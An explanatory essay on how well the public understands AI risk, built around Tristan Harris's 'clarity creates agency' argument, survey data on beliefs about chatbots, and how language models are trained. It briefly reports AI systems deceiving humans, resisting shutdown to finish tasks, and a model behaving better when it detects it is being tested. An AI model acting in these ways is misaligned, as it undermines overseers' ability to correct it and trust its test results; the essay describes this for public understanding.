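# Public Understanding of AI Risk and Its Effect on Policy Choices

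## The claim that public understanding can change the course of AI

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) risk means what people outside the field believe about the dangers of AI and how accurate those beliefs are. Some campaigners, film-makers and researchers argue that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways most people have not seen, and that societies would choose to develop it differently if people understood this. Some critics think the dangers are overstated. Others accept the dangers but doubt that explaining them to the public will do much to reduce them.

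The argument's best-known proponent is Tristan Harris, an American technology ethicist. Harris worked at Google in the early 2010s, where his slide presentation about the power of a few designers over everyone else's attention spread through the company. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he says he turned to AI in January 2023, when people inside the major AI companies called him, said that the race between their employers was out of control, and asked him to use his contacts in Washington to raise the alarm.

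Harris told the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2025 that "clarity creates agency" (*Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, 2025). The edited text, *The Narrow Path* (2025), has "Clarity generates agency". Harris applies this idea to the people who build AI as much as to the public. As long as the world is confused about AI, Harris argues, each developer thinks that somebody else will build it if they don't, knows that the other developers think so too, and concludes that it is sensible to race. If everyone knew that everyone regards the present path as insane, it would be sensible to look for another path together, even before anyone knows what it is. Harris believes that this has happened before, with nuclear testing, human germline editing and the ozone layer.

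The Center for Humane Technology has built its work around the same idea. Its *What We Do* describes a two-step loop: create clarity about the incentives of technology companies, then change those incentives through policy work, lawsuits and public campaigns.

### The argument as a chain

Taken apart, the argument has seven links:

1. AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that matter for how societies should handle it.
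2. Most of the public does not grasp those differences.
3. Films, news reports and talks can explain them.
4. People who come to understand them change their views of AI.
5. Changed views turn into political demand.
6. Knowledge that rivals share lets them coordinate instead of racing.
7. Policy changes, and the development of AI changes with it.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. If each were 80 percent likely to hold, independently of the rest, all seven would hold about 21 percent of the time. The real links are not independent, and some can hold in part, so the figure only illustrates how a series of plausible steps can be doubtful as a whole. Policy can also change without all seven links holding. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Bringing Clarity to the Public*, the center's experts brief company and government decision-makers in private, and an official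 they persuade may change a policy that no voter has asked about.

Millions of people can watch a film and take away a message its makers did not intend. Part of the reason is framing, which means presenting a subject so that some features stand out more than others. For example, a report on software that reads X-rays can open with the tumours it finds or the ones it misses. People also bring their own mental models, which are the working pictures they have of how something functions and use to predict what it will do. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey study, notes that its respondents who reported worry about AI-based decisions may have been imagining an autonomous general intelligence, while the researchers meant the statistical models already in use.

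Even a well-informed and worried public may not ask for any policy if AI risk has low salience, meaning that people rank it below other issues. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and then vote based on the price of food. Staff at the Center for Humane Technology evidently expect this gap, since their page promoting the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* directs viewers to a movement they can join and to seven policy principles, including liability for AI companies and internationally agreed limits.

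*The Social Dilemma* is a reason for caution about this claim. In another transcript from The Singju Post (2026), the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) tells Tristan Harris that half of humanity seems to have seen the film, but that "we still have a problem with social media". The remark doesn't show at what point between public awareness and change the film's influence failed, or whether things would be worse if nobody had made it.

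Coordination between rivals depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the heads of two AI companies each privately think the race is reckless, but neither knows that the other agrees, each expects the other to continue, and so both continue. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Harris makes a similar point about the public, saying that people who worry about one side of AI often don't know that others worry too, and feel alienated. On this view, a film could matter even if it taught its viewers nothing new, provided everyone knew that everyone else had seen it. Rivals who share this knowledge may still not trust one another to stop.

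### Two senses of clarity

Harris uses "clarity" in two senses. The first is an accurate understanding of what AI is and where its development is heading. He seems to mean this in a podcast transcript from The Great Simplification (2026), where he says the key is to be "clear-eyed about the nature of what we're facing". The second is the judgment that the current path is unacceptable. In the TED talk, he wants to replace confusion with "global clarity that the current path is insane", and agreement on that judgment is the first of his two conditions for choosing another path.

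A person can understand AI accurately without reaching the same verdict about it. Harris conveys how powerful AI may become by borrowing the image of a country of geniuses in a data centre from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he can hardly think Amodei misunderstands it. Ted Tremper, a producer of *The AI Doc*, told the Center's podcast that the heads of the AI companies have said publicly that the technology could cause catastrophic harm. They continue to build it. An executive who accepts the danger can still believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one.

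Harris replies that such people are trapped. In the 2026 interview, he says Anthropic would like to be careful, but if it does not match its competitors' models in power and speed of release, it drops out of the race and loses its influence. If he is right, some executives may share the verdict but feel unable to act on it. Whether or not they share it, knowing the danger has not been enough to make them change course.

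The two senses require different evidence. A quiz can test whether a film left its viewers better informed. Whether they reject the present path also depends on their values and how they judge the odds. A film could lead them to reject it without informing them.

### How a language model is made

An accurate understanding of AI would include at least some idea of how the systems are made. Much of the current debate is about language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, and especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

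Developers begin by collecting trillions of words of text, including web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

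During training, the model receives a passage, such as "she put the kettle on to", and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program checks which token actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "boil" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if the model gave it one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this process across the whole collection of text. Grammar, facts about the world and the rules of programming languages all help in predicting text, so the model learns a good deal of each.

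At this stage the model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They adjust the first model's parameters to make the answers that the second model scores highly more likely. Developers also give the model problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

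A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it answers a question. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. An agent works in much the same way, except that some of its output is commands, which other software carries out before feeding the results back to the model.

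In the 2026 interview, Harris says that engineers do not really code such a system but grow a "digital brain" on the contents of the internet, without knowing what it will be able to do. This is a fair summary of training, since nobody writes the model's rules line by line. He also equates parameters with neurons, which is less accurate, because parameters correspond more closely to the strengths of the connections between neurons.

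### The deficit model and its critics

The hope that explanation will change opinion is much older than the current debate on AI. Researchers in science communication have argued about it since the 1980s, and they call its simplest form the deficit model. Simis (2016) describes this as the assumption that a lack of public support for science and technology stems from ignorance. If so, the remedy is to give people the facts they lack.

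Accounts of the dispute often start with *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report written for Britain's Royal Society by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group argued that better public understanding could promote national prosperity, raise the quality of decisions and enrich people's lives. It was more careful than its later reputation suggests, since it expected better decisions but didn't promise the "right" ones, and it warned that wider understanding would not automatically produce a consensus. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, reread the report and found no real endorsement of the deficit model, though a reader later pointed her to a passage that comes closer. She traced the model's name to an opponent, the sociologist Brian Wynne, who used it in a draft paper for a 1988 workshop.

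The research programme that followed the report gave the critics much of their evidence. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, summarised part of it. John Ziman was a physicist who had sat on Bodmer's committee, and he still found public ignorance distressing. In a survey of British adults, the average score on very simple questions was about eleven out of twenty. Yet most of the same people understood the practical logic of drug testing very well. Knowledge was only weakly linked to general attitudes to science. On particular subjects, better-informed people were more supportive of obviously useful work, such as more powerful computers, and more opposed to morally contentious work, such as research on human embryos. Ziman also reported that people judge a source by its apparent interests, and that they do not carry stable, if incomplete, models of the world in their heads.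 That last finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a wrong mental model of AI with a right one.

Wynne's own evidence, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), came from long interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain had brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Scientists at first advised that there would be no effects. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had assumed that the soil would lock up the caesium, as alkaline clay does, but the hills have acid peat, from which plants take the caesium up again.

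Researchers fenced sheep into plots to test a remedy. The farmers warned them that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition, but the researchers ignored this and later abandoned the experiments for that reason. The farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex and remembered the authorities' secrecy about a reactor fire there in 1957. Wynne attributes their distrust to the record of the institutions giving the advice and to the way the experts treated farmers' knowledge, rather than to a failure to understand. Four decades after the Bodmer report, the Royal Society itself stresses dialogue with the public.

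Who explains AI may matter as much as the explanation. Many of the people who explain it either sell it or campaign against it, and audiences will probably notice. Values also matter. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI across countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted people's judgments of AI better than anything else it measured, though the strength of the link varied from place to place. Someone whose opinion of AI rests on such a belief may well keep that opinion after learning how a language model works.

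Harris holds a qualified version of the deficit model. He wants people to know more, but he also thinks they avoid facing the problem. In his account of social media, people first doubted the harm or preferred not to face it, and then called it inevitable. With AI, he says, they feel overwhelmed and shut down. If so, giving them more facts might make this reaction worse.

Still, knowledge of science is related to attitudes toward it. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science, after controlling for other possible explanations. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Sturgis and Allum had earlier concluded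 that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in combination with other influences. *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* (2016) similarly concludes that the deficit model has a necessary but insufficient role.

These are correlations, and liking science may lead people to learn about it as easily as learning about it leads them to like it. Harris also expects people who understand AI better to become more alarmed about its present course, whereas people who know more science tend to think better of science. Embryo research would be a better precedent for him, because Ziman found more opposition to it among the better informed. Allum and colleagues also found that the relationship between knowledge and attitudes varies considerably between scientific fields, so the general pattern is a poor guide to AI.

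## What people think AI is and how it works

The second step in the argument is that most people do not grasp what sets AI apart. Surveys largely support this on one basic matter, how a chatbot answers a question. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling company Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and released the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, found that 45 percent, the largest group, believed the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 percent believed it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28 percent picked the best of the four answers, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Random guessing would have produced 25 percent.

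People did somewhat better on how a chatbot learns to write. 39 percent knew that it is trained on huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought programmers wrote down rules and 23 percent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. So at least 11 percent of respondents knew about the training text but were wrong about what happens afterwards. The mistake is understandable, because people might well expect a machine trained on that much text to keep a copy of it.

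Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistaken belief that they look up answers in a database. Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know how the systems learn, but only 27 percent of regular users knew how chatbots produce answers, and 44 percent thought the answers came from a database.

The idea of AI as a program that follows instructions also appears in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. The researchers had already told respondents that AI lets machines learn and that some systems can work without human supervision. The statement is ambiguous, though, because a chatbot does usually wait for a request. Sixty-five percent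 of respondents agreed that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Because the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, at least 7 percent of respondents agreed with both statements.

Such answers fit Ziman's finding that people do not carry stable mental models of the world. Some respondents probably had no idea of how a chatbot works until a pollster offered them four possible answers. Still, the ideas people form seem to matter for how they treat the technology. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), an interview study, identified four ideas of where personal data goes when a chatbot connects to other services, and found that participants' trust in the system was linked to which idea they held.

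### Definitions in people's own words

Pollsters can avoid suggesting answers by asking people to define AI themselves. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, did this in a pilot survey of 250 people. It published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026). The answers probably predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because the institute ran the pilot before a series of experiments that it dates to between July 2022 and March 2023.

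Four themes emerged from the definitions:

- AI mimics human intelligence and can do what humans do.
- Humans create AI, and it needs their input, programming and design.
- AI is computation, such as machine learning and mathematical algorithms.
- AI is a sentient, autonomous entity.

The database is missing from this list, perhaps because few participants had yet used a chatbot that answered their questions.

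After giving their definitions, participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, including "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is only as good as the data it is given". They then answered unrelated questions as a distraction, read one of five short definitions chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, and average ratings moved towards the beliefs that the institute considers accurate. The two most effective definitions also made participants less likely to see AI as sentient. One was a plain statement that AI is a computer process for identifying patterns, and the other added that it lacks human awareness or consciousness.

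This is weak evidence that a definition can teach people much. Every participant read one, so the institute could not tell how much ratings would have changed just from answering the same questions twice. Participants also gave their second ratings soon after reading, when they could simply repeat what they had read about AI having no consciousness.

The institute's lesson conflicts with the one Harris teaches. The institute counts "AI is a computer process designed by humans" as an accurate belief, whereas Harris wants people to understand that engineers grow these systems without designing them in detail. The institute was mainly concerned with bias in health care, policing and child welfare, where software finds patterns in old records and carries past unfairness forward. "Pattern-finding process" suits that purpose because it draws attention to the data, while Harris's "digital brain"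 draws attention to a system whose abilities surprise the people who made it.

AI is sometimes described as a program that finds patterns in data and sometimes as a "digital brain," and both descriptions are partly true. Training does find patterns in data, but few people would guess from this that the resulting system can write software or carry out a plan. "Digital brain" makes those abilities easier to believe, but it also suggests that the system thinks and feels as people do. Someone who heard both descriptions might reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong.

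### How a wrong picture predicts the wrong hazard

People who think AI follows written rules expect it to fail the way ordinary software does. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, they assume that a programmer wrote a bad rule or left one out, and that the company can find the mistake and fix it. But a language model has no such rule to fix. Its developers can train it on better answers or add a filter that blocks some outputs. However, further training adjusts many parameters, and the bad advice may return when somebody words the request differently. Thinking of AI as written rules also leads people to check mainly what the programmers intended, which makes it easy to overlook behaviour that nobody intended.

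A language model can cite a court case that never took place, because it produces words that are likely in that position. People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database would not expect this. They would expect the errors of a reference book, such as missing or outdated entries, and would assume that every citation exists because the chatbot found it somewhere. Mishra suspects that this misconception leads people to trust what chatbots tell them more than they should.

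Yet many people who misunderstand how AI works still seem to expect it to make mistakes. Eom and colleagues found that 74 percent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53 percent had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real. About 68 percent rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. People who don't know why chatbots make mistakes can still learn from experience that they do. The belief that chatbots look up answers in a database is partly true of those that search the web before answering, although the model still writes the reply and can misreport the pages it finds.

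Thinking of AI as a reference book probably does more harm when people try to understand AI agents, because a reference book does not act. Someone who sees AI as a store of answers will struggle to make sense of a report that an AI agent broke into a computer system, and may assume that a person did it.

People who see AI as an imitation of human thought expect it to have human strengths and weaknesses. They may assume that a language model that can prove a difficult theorem can also follow a simple instruction, as a person normally could, but this is not guaranteed. They may also take a chatbot's apology as a sign that it has learned from its mistake. Since a model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, the apology by itself does not prevent the same mistake in the next conversation.

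An AI system that has learned to finish its tasks could resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish them once it is off, even if it has no feelings. People would miss this important risk if they thought AI was dangerous only when it became conscious and came to resent people or want its freedom. They would watch for signs of consciousness and assume that a machine without feelings is safe.

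The correct survey answer, "guessing what words should come next," can still mislead people. It sounds like the suggestions on a phone keyboard and leaves out the later training on hard problems, so a person might infer that such a system could never do anything difficult. Someone who gives the right answer could therefore underestimate AI more than someone who imagines a brain.

### Where the pictures come from

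Personal use is an obvious source of the database picture. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, one of the most common uses. Users type a question and get an answer, much as they do with a search engine. Many people also come across AI without looking for it. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) found that, over one month, around six in ten of the people studied visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare.

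Fiction may now have less influence than people in the field tend to assume. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. But a film can still supply people's image of what might go wrong with AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch pictures self-driving trucks running up and down his local interstate day and night. He also brings up *The Terminator* as something people relate to, but adds that he doesn't know where AI will land, so he seems to use the film more as a common reference than as a forecast.

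People also pick up words about AI from each other, sometimes before they know what the words mean. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 47 percent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up, but only 40 percent said they knew what people meant by it. When the Searchlight survey offered several meanings, 51 percent chose the right one, and 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. The term seems to have encouraged some people to wrongly imagine that AI has a mind.

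News and social media can spread a warning quickly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months drew 142 million views on X in September 2026 by warning that AI could end humanity. The company's chief executive had been giving Axios similar warnings for years. People can learn from a short post that someone inside an AI company is afraid, but the post has little room to explain how the technology works.

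The way a product is presented also affects what people believe about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants watched three videos, less than five minutes in total, then rated 40 mental capacities that a language model might have. Videos that presented the models as companions changed which capacities people attributed to them. Months of advertising for AI friends may have a larger effect than a few minutes of video.

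### What people think AI can do

Almost half of Americans feel well informed about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 14 percent of adults felt they knew a great deal about it and 31 percent a good amount. The combined share was slightly higher a year earlier.

Tests of what people know about AI give less flattering results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, or when it might. Only 24 percent got at least 12 right, while 61 percent got between 8 and 11. Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. High scorers used AI about as much as adults overall, so here too, using AI seems to teach people little about it.

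The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey, and its position may have influenced the choice of questions. The answer key will also become outdated, because it treated the belief that AI could not yet run a successful company as correct. Another question, whether AI can have genuine emotions, is as much a philosophical dispute as a factual question about capabilities.

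People can know a lot about what AI does for its users without knowing that it can work against them. This gap matters for Harris's argument because deception and resistance to shutdown are among the abilities that make AI different from earlier technologies.

Experts and the public also differ in their forecasts of AI progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked AI experts and members of the public to predict the same developments. On questions about capabilities, their views matched in only 9 percent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the public.

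The public did not expect less of AI than the experts on every question. It gave higher odds that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Perhaps people who think of AI as a superhuman calculator expect mathematics to be easy for it. Expert forecasts are not a measure of what AI can do, because experts can also underestimate how fast it will improve.

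In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. It is hard to tell how well they understand AI now, because surveys from 2025 tested knowledge of models that developers have since surpassed, and most people do not see the newest systems at work. Axios describes an average mid-career manager, who has limited time to experiment with AI, and a data scientist at Anthropic as living in two worlds.

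### Beliefs about consciousness

The public and AI researchers have fairly similar views on whether AI is conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher put the probability that some AI already had it at 1 percent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 percent. For 2034, the medians were 25 percent among researchers and 30 percent among the public. For 2100, they were 70 and 60 percent.

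A minority of people are much more convinced than the median respondent. The public's average estimate for 2024 was 16 percent, more than three times its median. This may help explain why *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that about one in five US adults surveyed in 2021 and 2023 believed some AI was already sentient.

The public and researchers differ more on which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. People who hold the public's view may wrongly conclude that AI will never do these jobs well because they are sure it feels nothing, or that it feels something because they see it do one of them well.

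Consciousness also affects how dangerous people think AI is. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. This view may be right, but a campaign that makes AI seem alive could alarm people for a reason largely unrelated to the campaigners' concerns.

It is also hard to say who is misinformed about AI consciousness, because there is no agreed test for it. The FrameWorks Institute treated the idea that AI can develop a consciousness as a misconception, yet the median researcher thinks AI will probably have subjective experience by the end of the century.

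Few American voters think AI should ever have legal rights or personhood. According to The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77 percent of registered voters said in June 2026 that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, while 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among voters under 30, 21 percent supported eligibility. The question was about what status AI should have, so a voter could think AI is conscious and still choose "tool".

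### Judging AI as a user and as a citizen

People's answers about AI also depend on whether they are thinking of their own chatbot or of AI's effect on the country. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that AI is a varied and shifting concept and that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question.

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven investigated an apparent contradiction between two well-known polls from 2025. Ipsos found Americans evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while in Pew's poll, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by five to one. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most had considered only effects on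 individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62 percent said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. Nobody assigned respondents to think about themselves or about society, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its social effects.

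Polls that ask the same people both questions avoid this problem. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports one by Fox News. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, covers another, which ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran in autumn 2026. Pew asked similar pairs of questions, as did Eom and colleagues.

| Survey | AI's effect on oneself | AI's effect on society |
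|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 24% highly risky, 25% highly beneficial | 49% highly risky, 26% highly beneficial |
| Fox News (Balara), November 2025 | 50% good in day-to-day life | 37% good |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 23% positive, 31% negative | 16% positive, 40% negative |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH), autumn 2026 | 50% good, 49% bad | 42% good, 57% bad |

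In each survey people judged AI more harshly as citizens than as users. Favourable answers differed by 7 to 13 points in the last three surveys, much less than the 31 points between Second Raven's two groups. The figures from Eom and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from perceived risks. Respondents were twice as likely to see AI as highly risky for society as for themselves, but about equally likely to see it as highly beneficial for either.

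People can have good reason to judge AI differently as users and as citizens. A translator may find a chatbot useful every day and still expect it to ruin the profession. For campaigners, this means that a film about AI and society may lower viewers' opinion of AI simply by getting them to think as citizens for two hours, even if it doesn't change their idea of how a chatbot works.

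## What sets AI apart from earlier technologies

The public's mistakes about AI matter to Harris's argument only if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Harris claims five differences: developers grow AI systems instead of writing them, they cannot predict what the systems will be able to do, progress in AI speeds up progress in every other field, nobody can control AI reliably, and it is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Such claims can be true of AI without setting it apart, because doctors, plant breeders and electrical engineers have dealt with some of the same problems.

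### Grown rather than written

In the April 2026 interview in The Singju Post, Harris contrasts AI with decades of software that people wrote line by line, so that everything a computer did came from logic and human choice. He is right about language models, whose parameters come from training.

When a bank's computer system miscalculates someone's interest, an engineer can usually find the faulty instructions and rewrite them, but nobody can do that with a language model. Nobody fully understands the bank's system either, since it may contain millions of lines of code written by people who left long ago.

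Doctors have often used drugs that nobody fully understood. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Breeding is an even closer match to AI, because breeders choose the parents and keep the offspring they like without designing the result. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps. They withdrew it about three years later, after researchers found high levels of a natural toxin in it.

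Producing something without understanding how it works is not new, though it is unusual in software. Doctors could use aspirin without understanding it because it has only a few effects on the body and the molecule stays the same from year to year. A language model will attempt any task a user can put into words, which makes it harder to test than a drug or a crop, and its developer may replace it within months.

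### Abilities that nobody planned

Harris also says that AI systems pick up abilities their makers never meant to teach. He gives the example of a model trained on the internet that could answer questions in English and then suddenly answered them in Farsi, although "no one taught it that language".

The example probably goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among small models. On a test of question answering in Persian, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

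Large collections of web text include Persian pages, so a model trained on them has usually seen plenty of Persian, even if nobody set out to teach it the language. Saying that no one taught the model Persian is therefore misleading. A similar story spread in April 2023, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had picked up Bengali without training in it. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the training text of Google's model PaLM included Bengali. Bengali made up only 0.026 percent of the 780 billion tokens, but that is still about 200 million tokens.

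More surprisingly, a skill can carry over from one language to another. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, often followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96 percent of the examples in its further training were in English. Researchers at Anthropic found a likely reason in 2025. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced its internal activity. Some of the same components represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages. If a model stores ideas in a form partly independent of the words for them, practice at answering questions in English should also help it answer them in Persian.

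Researchers disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the suddenness often comes from how the tests are scored. Many tests, including the Persian one, gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

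| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Steady improvement at predicting single tokens looks sudden when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models with a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked mostly gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

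Scoring methods don't fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because partial success can be useless. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and predicting when a model will be able to break into a computer means predicting when it will complete the whole task.

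Developers can predict a model's average performance better than its particular abilities. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error in predicting text from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The length of the tasks that models can finish has also followed a fairly regular trend. Understanding AI reports estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and measures a task by how long it would take a human programmer. The model behind the original ChatGPT could finish tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was double that of the previous leader, which was only two months older.

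A government can expect from a trend like this that models will handle longer tasks next year, but it cannot tell which dangerous tasks will be among them. Harris is right that developers learn about many abilities only by testing for them. Drug companies have had the same experience. Pfizer was testing sildenafil for angina when volunteers reported erections as a side effect, and the company later sold the drug as Viagra to treat erectile dysfunction.

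### What researchers can see inside a model

Harris compares studying an AI model to scanning a brain, which can show which part is active during a thought but not everything the person is capable of. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a brain scan is blurred, while engineers can record every number inside a model, change any of them and run the same input again. The hard part is working out what billions of these numbers do together, which researchers call interpretability.

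In the 2025 Anthropic study, researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, together producing 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it wrongly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers also said that their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding even a short prompt took hours of work.

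Developers have begun to use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, in safety testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found patterns inside the model that represented the idea of being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. Some of a model's good behaviour in tests may therefore depend on detecting the test. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using partial methods that solve particular problems.

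Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and list what it can do. The University of Surrey's 2026 commentary *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* describes such systems as "poorly understood, both theoretically and practically". Harris's term "black box" fairly describes a model as a whole, although researchers can now see into parts of it.

### Speeding up other fields

In his TED talk, Harris says that better AI can speed up every field of science and technology at once, whereas an advance in rocketry does not help biotechnology, or vice versa.

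Economists would recognise AI as a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who popularised the term in the 1990s, meant a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in those industries. Electricity, a standard example, gave factories motors, made aluminium cheap and made radio possible, and both rocket engineers and biologists depend on it. Computers later had similar effects. Electricity and ordinary computers mostly gave researchers better tools, but AI can also take over some of the reasoning.

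The clearest evidence that AI can solve problems people have not comes from mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method for such numbers, from 1969, needed 49. AI systems have since solved famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success.

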